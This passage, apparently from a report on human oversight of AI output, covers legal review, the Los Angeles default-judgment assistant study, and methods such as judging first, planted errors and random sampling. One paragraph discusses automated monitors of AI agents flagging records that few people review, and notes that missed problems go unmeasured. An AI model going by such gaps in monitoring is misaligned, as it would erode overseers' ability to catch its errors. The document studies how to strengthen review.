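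Aviation offers a closer parallel to the lawyer's signature. A US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. It has stayed the same for decades, although autopilots now do most of the flying. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. All 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part on other aircraft.

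Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had months to find the software fault before the story became public, and that the technicians could not have seen the fault. She chose famous accidents and studied public perceptions more than court rulings, so her work shows how misplaced blame arises but not how often.

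Most of the lawyers whom judges have sanctioned for citing invented cases were not in a moral crumple zone, because they could have looked the cases up. An associate whose firm allows her ten minutes per brief is much closer to being in one. The four conditions suggest a way to tell these situations apart, which is to identify the missing condition and who removed it. The associate doesn't know the brief because her firm didn't give her enough time to study it, so whoever set the quota deserves much of the blame, even though a court may sanction only the person who signed.

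### Should the institution have to answer first?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that lawmakers are wrong to rely on human oversight as a safeguard. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and found that these policies require people to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests they can't do reliably. The policies also make poor tools look safe, which lets officials and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff.

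In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief has said that the system is wrong 96% of the time. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green accepts that the detectives could have done better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

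Green finds the reasoning in *Loomis* circular. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. But a score is only worth using if it can change some sentences, and in that case the court's original worry remains.

Green wants agencies to write a justification that first shows the tool is appropriate at all. He thinks some uses should be off limits however accurate the tool is. For other uses, he wants the agency to consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

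| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Where the table gives "mainly or only people", people decide alone by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after launch. Green's model for public approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

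A law firm has no voters, but it could owe its clients similar evidence. A well-tested program could calculate a filing deadline alone, because the task needs little discretion. Choosing the tenant's main argument needs much more, so the firm with the unread pipeline would first have to show that its agent chooses better than its lawyers do without it. That is hard to show when a new model may replace the agent before the tests are finished. Green argues that governments should not use a tool without such evidence.

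His view of human reviewers now looks too bleak, at least outside government. He wrote before chatbots were widely used, and people have since done better when conversing with a language model than when working alone. Breast screening by AI and a human reader has also performed well in a large trial. But these results support his main demand, because researchers tested the combination of person and machine instead of assuming it would work.

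The case for keeping a named person is that they can explain a particular decision, which institutional testing can't do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want human control partly so that people have "a place to turn to" when things go wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat answering other people's "why" questions as part of social life, even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. The tenant might learn from a firm's test results that its agent picks the best argument 95% of the time, but not what happened in her case. A lawyer who knows the file can explain the choice to her, and can correct it if she points out something the lawyer missed.

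Green doesn't propose removing people, so an institution could satisfy both sides by testing the tool and naming someone who is accountable for each result. The two sides conflict when an institution names someone instead of testing the tool.

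## How can work be arranged so that review is real?

Review is most likely to be real when reviewers can quickly check each claim against its source, form their own view before they see the AI's output, and work for an organisation that measures what they miss. Researchers have tested source links and independent first judgments in experiments, and a firm can measure what its reviewers miss with simple statistics. Limits on volume, review logs and a right to refuse are also common recommendations, but there is much less evidence for them.

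### Evidence that a reviewer can check

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask to win by default judgment. No opponent points out problems with the claim, so the court has to find them itself. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, and staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, during which they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

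The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. Three law students assessed each case independently, and the majority view counted as correct. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

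Worledge and colleagues then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements. It answers each question in three steps:

1. Software searches the case file, which averages about 55 pages, and retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the lines and tables that bear on the question. A program looks for each one in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find.
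3. The model writes a recommendation and a short explanation based on the passages that remain.

If the assistant reports that a debtor last paid on December 4, 2022, the reviewer sees the sentence in the complaint that gives the date and can open the page with that sentence highlighted. This design blocks invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one or miss a page that contradicts it.

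In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Those with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. At that pace, students with the assistant would need a little over four minutes for seven requirements, close to the time the court's attorneys have.

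The table separates the defects that students caught from the sound cases that they let through.

| Type of defect | Defective cases rejected, without and with AI | Sound cases accepted, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should prevent judgment (11 cases) | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% |
| Should reduce the award (18 cases) | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% |
| Plaintiff should amend (44 cases) | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% |

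The assistant clearly helped students notice excessive claims, but for the most serious defects the improvement was only one extra case out of 11. Much of the overall gain came from students raising fewer false objections.

Some students relied on the assistant too much. On every requirement, students using it accepted a wrong recommendation in a few cases that students without it had judged correctly. They still caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by accepting wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

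The students were new to this work, had more than twice the attorneys' average time and followed an explicit checklist, which the court does not normally use. A single session also can't show whether reviewers grow careless over months of use, so Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

Linked evidence probably works best when checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. The Los Angeles results fit this pattern. A reviewer can confirm the balance of the debt from a highlighted line, and errors about it fell by 62%. Deciding whether the documents prove an unbroken chain of ownership takes more reasoning, and students caught only half of the six defects of that kind with or without the assistant.

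Source links can also help people work faster without improving their comprehension. In *JudgmentLens* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), sixteen readers without legal training used a system that linked explanations to passages in court judgments. They finished sooner and felt that they understood more, but their comprehension scores did not reliably improve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned display of an agent's work that set out its assumptions and the requirements of the task. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

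The Los Angeles assistant also took a lot of work to prepare. Lawyers and court staff had to agree on what counts as meeting each requirement, and the researchers wrote separate search and drafting instructions for each part. If the court changes its rules, someone has to update the software too, and Worledge and colleagues worry that this could discourage reform.

### Judging before seeing the answer

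If a reviewer records her own view before she sees the machine's, the machine's view can't anchor her initial judgment. She can then compare the two and investigate the specific points where they differ.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. These three designs had similar effects, and the table combines their results.

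| How participants worked | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it overall |
|---|---|---|
| With advice and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| With a delaying design | 27% | 57% |
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |

The delaying designs prevented almost half of the harm from wrong advice, but they did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Participants also found them more complex. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, yet liked these designs less than immediate advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, too, the designs that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating.

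Professionals who form their own judgment before seeing an AI's advice may hardly use that advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less than those who saw its findings immediately, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their minds. They took no longer, but they considered the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who ignored it also missed chances to correct their own mistakes.

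*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found little difference between having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion and having them judge it after. The 70 doctors in the trial scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they did, a gap that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first added about a minute to cases that took ten or eleven minutes, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who didn't follow the instructions. The AI alone scored higher than either group, though not significantly, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors use good advice. It provides little evidence about how well they resist bad advice, which is the main reason to have them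 judge first.

The AI can also be anchored by the doctor's judgment. In a sample of cases from this trial, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 published cases with 21 configurations of eight models, all told to do their own analysis. When a simulated doctor's notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o included it almost 30 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore keep her first judgment out of the prompt, because agreement means little if the model has copied her.

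Judging first can also fail to reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric risk of violence, with 373 participants, that tested three designs meant to force independent thought. None worked. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a review of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when work was handed from one to the other. This result is a reason not to separate the person and the machine for longer than necessary, although a hand-off isn't the same as judging first.

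The method makes most sense when the person has information the machine may lack, or when one serious error matters more than average accuracy. A lawyer who has read the file needs only a few minutes to write down her preferred argument, the facts she would rely on and any precedent she expects to see.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by giving them some work it knows to be wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure of this kind for scientific work. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. The reviewer should also receive unaltered copies, to show how often she objects to correct work.

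If reviewers find 26 of 40 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 65%, with a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 15 points, so the true rate is probably between 50% and 80%. Halving the margin would take about 160 planted errors.

This test works even when real errors are too rare to count, and it can include omissions. A tester could take a brief that relies on the landlord's reply, delete the passage about the reply, and see whether a reviewer with the case file notices. The best mistakes to plant are ones the system has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

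*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests that use planted errors. Checklists are quicker but can't show that reviewers catch errors. A proper test takes expertise and time, and it is unclear how often a firm should repeat it as software and staff change. The firm also needs a reliable list of the planted errors so that none stay in the work afterwards. There is good evidence that planted errors reveal what reviewers miss, but much less evidence that routine testing makes reviewers more careful.

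### Sampling work that nobody reads

When a system produces more than anyone can read, a firm can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen outputs contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be even lower.

By the rule of three, if a sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule applies only to samples with no errors; a single error in 300 outputs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

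The sample that people review has to be random. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, of which people review about 50. Reading flagged records is a sensible way to find problems, but it can't show how often the monitors miss them. Even a random sample would give little reassurance about rare disasters at this scale. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so there must be at least 50 million records a week, and a 1% error rate would mean at least 500,000 errors.

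Sampling also requires comparable outputs. Where routine letters follow a template, reviewers can use a sample to estimate how often the process goes wrong. But Williams objects that every brief is different, and reviewers can't tell from a sample whether a particular brief is sound.

### Two thousand contracts a month

Suppose a firm uses AI to process 2,000 supplier contracts a month. The system records the main terms of each contract and lists any departures from the firm's standard terms. A lawyer takes half an hour to read a contract in full, so reading them all would take 1,000 hours a month, the full-time work of more than six lawyers. The firm instead has lawyers read 200 contracts and a random 300 of the remaining 1,800 in full, which takes 250 hours.

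The lawyers find no errors in the 300 contracts except some that the firm planted. If they notice every error, the error rate among the 1,800 is probably below 1% by the rule of three (3/300), which allows up to 18 faulty records. But they find only 26 of the 40 planted errors, or 65%. If they catch the same share of real errors, reading 300 contracts is worth about as much as reading 195 perfectly, and the limit rises to 3/195, or 1.5%, which is about 28 faulty records.

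The overall catch rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. Suppose the lawyers found 18 of 20 wrong figures but only 8 of 20 missing clauses. For missing clauses, their reading of 300 contracts then counts as only 120 perfect readings, and the limit is 2.5%, or 45 contracts.

In the 200 contracts that they read in full, the lawyers found 13 genuine errors. If they caught 65% of the total, there were about 20 errors, and about seven remain. If the catch rate was anywhere from 50% to 80%, between three and 13 remain. For its largest contracts, the firm might therefore want a second reader who hasn't seen the first one's comments.

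The firm can choose which contracts to read in full by comparing the cost of a lawyer's time with the cost of a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, reading 100 contracts takes 50 hours and catches 0.65 errors on average, or about 77 hours per error caught. A full reading is worthwhile if a mistake would cost the firm more than 77 hours of a lawyer's time, as it would in a contract with unlimited liability or one that binds the firm for ten years.

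Unusual contracts also need a full reading, because a general sample contains too few of them. If 40 of the 1,800 were under foreign law, the sample would include about seven. Even if all seven records were correct, the error rate for foreign-law contracts could plausibly be as high as 35%. The first contracts after the supplier changes the model need a full reading too, because earlier samples came from the previous model's work.

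### Limits on volume

The argument for limiting each reviewer's workload is strong, but the evidence is indirect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's on average, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure. In Los Angeles, the law students who assessed cases for the audit took 14.1 minutes per case and found many defects that the court had missed, having spent an average of four minutes on each. The students also had better instructions, so time may explain only part of the difference.

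With a limit, the court would need two or three more attorneys, or people would wait longer for a decision. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours, roughly one attorney's working year. At 14.1 minutes each, they take about 7,000 hours.

None of this shows where to set a limit. Langer and colleagues mention maximum durations for oversight work only as a possible checklist item. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), such advice is often vague because most research on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument, and few researchers have studied the work itself. A firm could set its own limit by planting errors at different workloads and finding the workload at which reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

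### Logs and the authority to refuse

A review log records what a reviewer opened, how long she spent, what she changed and why. It is useful for detecting reviews that never happened, such as approvals signed within seconds. Williams reports that New York's court system keeps its judges' and staff's AI prompts for audit, and that a New York judge considers draft histories, metadata and prompt logs the only kind of evidence courts currently have about how people used AI.

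But a log can't show that a reviewer understood what she opened. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent while researchers recorded their actions, gaze and physiological signals. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no error message. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it. A log of their work would still have shown plenty of activity. Detailed logging also takes time, and reviewers may start opening documents just to have it logged.

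The other methods work only if reviewers have the authority to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their organisation to judge independently. The advice is sensible, but the paper doesn't measure how much any of these improves decisions. A firm can at least track how often managers reverse a refusal, and whether reviewers who refuse more are more likely to lose their bonuses.

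### Matching the method to the work

Judging first suits interactive use, where a person is already working on the case, and sampling suits automated use. The methods also differ in whether they can detect omissions.

| Method | Where it fits best | Errors of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Linked evidence | Interactive use, and automated use with a person approving results | Finds them if a checklist specifies what should be there |
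| Judging first | Interactive use | Finds them if the reviewer's own notes include the missing item |
| Planted errors | Anywhere that people review output | Measures how often reviewers notice them |
| Random sampling | Automated use | Finds them if the reader starts from the source material |
| Limits on volume | Anywhere that people review output | Gives reviewers time to look |
| Logs | Both, but mainly automated use | Can show that the system never opened a document |
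| Authority to refuse | Anywhere that people review output | Lets reviewers send incomplete work back |

The Los Angeles assistant could help catch omissions because the law lists what a debt buyer must file, and a missing sworn statement can be checked against that list. No such list covers whether the tenant's brief should mention the landlord's reply, so a lawyer working with an agent would do better to assess the case before reading the agent's work.

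The firm that files the system's answers to motions without reading them could have a lawyer check a random sample of cases each month. She would decide from the file alone what she would have argued, and only then read what the system had filed. At two and a half hours each, 30 cases would take 75 hours. Even if she found no serious omissions and missed none, the true rate of serious omissions across all the firm's cases could still be as high as 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 cases and 750 hours, which few firms would pay for. A one-in-ten risk of leaving out a client's best argument is too high for unread filing, so until the firm has much better evidence, a lawyer who has read the file needs to review each brief.
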